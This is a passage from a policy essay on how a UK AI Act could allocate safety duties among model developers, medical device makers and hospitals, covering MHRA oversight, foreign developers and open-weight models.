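Suppose a British company builds a hospital triage tool on the same model. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is already a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis or a similar medical purpose. The manufacturer has to show that the device meets the legal requirements, and an independent approved body checks devices in the higher risk classes. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can act if the device proves dangerous.

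A medical AI tool has a stated use, so the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can weigh its errors against its benefit to patients. Requiring a second full approval under a UK AI Act would add cost and could contradict the MHRA's decision. Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants a single AI regulator to set policy and enforce it. If Parliament creates one, the Act should still let the MHRA decide whether a medical tool is safe enough for patients, and should require the two regulators to share evidence.

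Device law leaves a gap because the developer of a general-purpose model did not intend it for medicine, and so is not normally the manufacturer of a medical device that uses it. If the developer updates the model, the device's failure rate might rise from 1% to 2%, doubling the number of critically ill patients it wrongly rates as able to wait.

Each of the three organisations can prevent a different part of this:

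- The model's developer can warn its customers before an update and keep the old version running while they test the new one.
- The tool's manufacturer can repeat its medical tests and refuse the update if the results are worse.
- The hospital can check that nurses still overrule bad ratings, and report mistakes.

NHS England already divides some of this work between manufacturers of health software and the organisations that use it. Each group has its own clinical safety standard, and both standards require a record of hazards and a safety case. Neither standard covers a model developer that has never dealt with the NHS.

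The Joint Committee on Human Rights would give heavier duties to organisations with more control. In the Lords debate on the Crime and Policing Bill in March, a speaker wanted regulations to define control across the whole AI supply chain (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Control is a sensible basis for dividing the duties, but the Act should prevent a developer from using a contract to pass its share to the hospital. It should also keep the duties separate, so that one organisation's failure does not excuse another's.

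### Developers abroad and models anyone can download

Most developers that a British AI Act would need to cover are based abroad. The UK government's AI power can cover foreign services if people in Britain can use them and there are reasonable grounds to believe they pose a material risk of significant harm to users in Britain. A similar test would cover an American company that sold its model to British customers.

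A legal definition of "safe AI" would not automatically give the regulator a developer's test results. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not make KBR, an American company with no place of business in Britain, hand over documents it held abroad, because Parliament had not made it clear enough that the office's power extended that far. An AI Act should therefore say expressly that a developer supplying the British market must produce evidence from its overseas laboratories.

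Collecting a fine from a foreign company is harder than imposing one. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan, which was already suing Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. As a stronger remedy, the Online Safety Act lets a court order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to stop dealing with a service. The equivalent for AI would be an order for British cloud companies to stop supplying a model and for large customers to stop using it. How much that hurt a company would depend on its sales in Britain, and it would make little difference to a company with none.

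A pause is even less useful once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. For these models, the trigger has to come before publication. The code would also have to require different evidence. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so the developer should give testers a reasonable budget to retrain the model, then test it with the safeguards removed.

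The Act would have to say who counts as the developer after somebody changes a model. If a start-up retrains the model to be better at hacking and sells the result, the start-up should have to justify that version. The original developer should remain responsible for dangers it could reasonably have foreseen before publication, including those from obvious ways of retraining the model. If a hospital supplier used the same weights in a triage tool, it would have to prove the tool's safety under device law, even if the people who trained the model were anonymous or beyond the reach of a British court.
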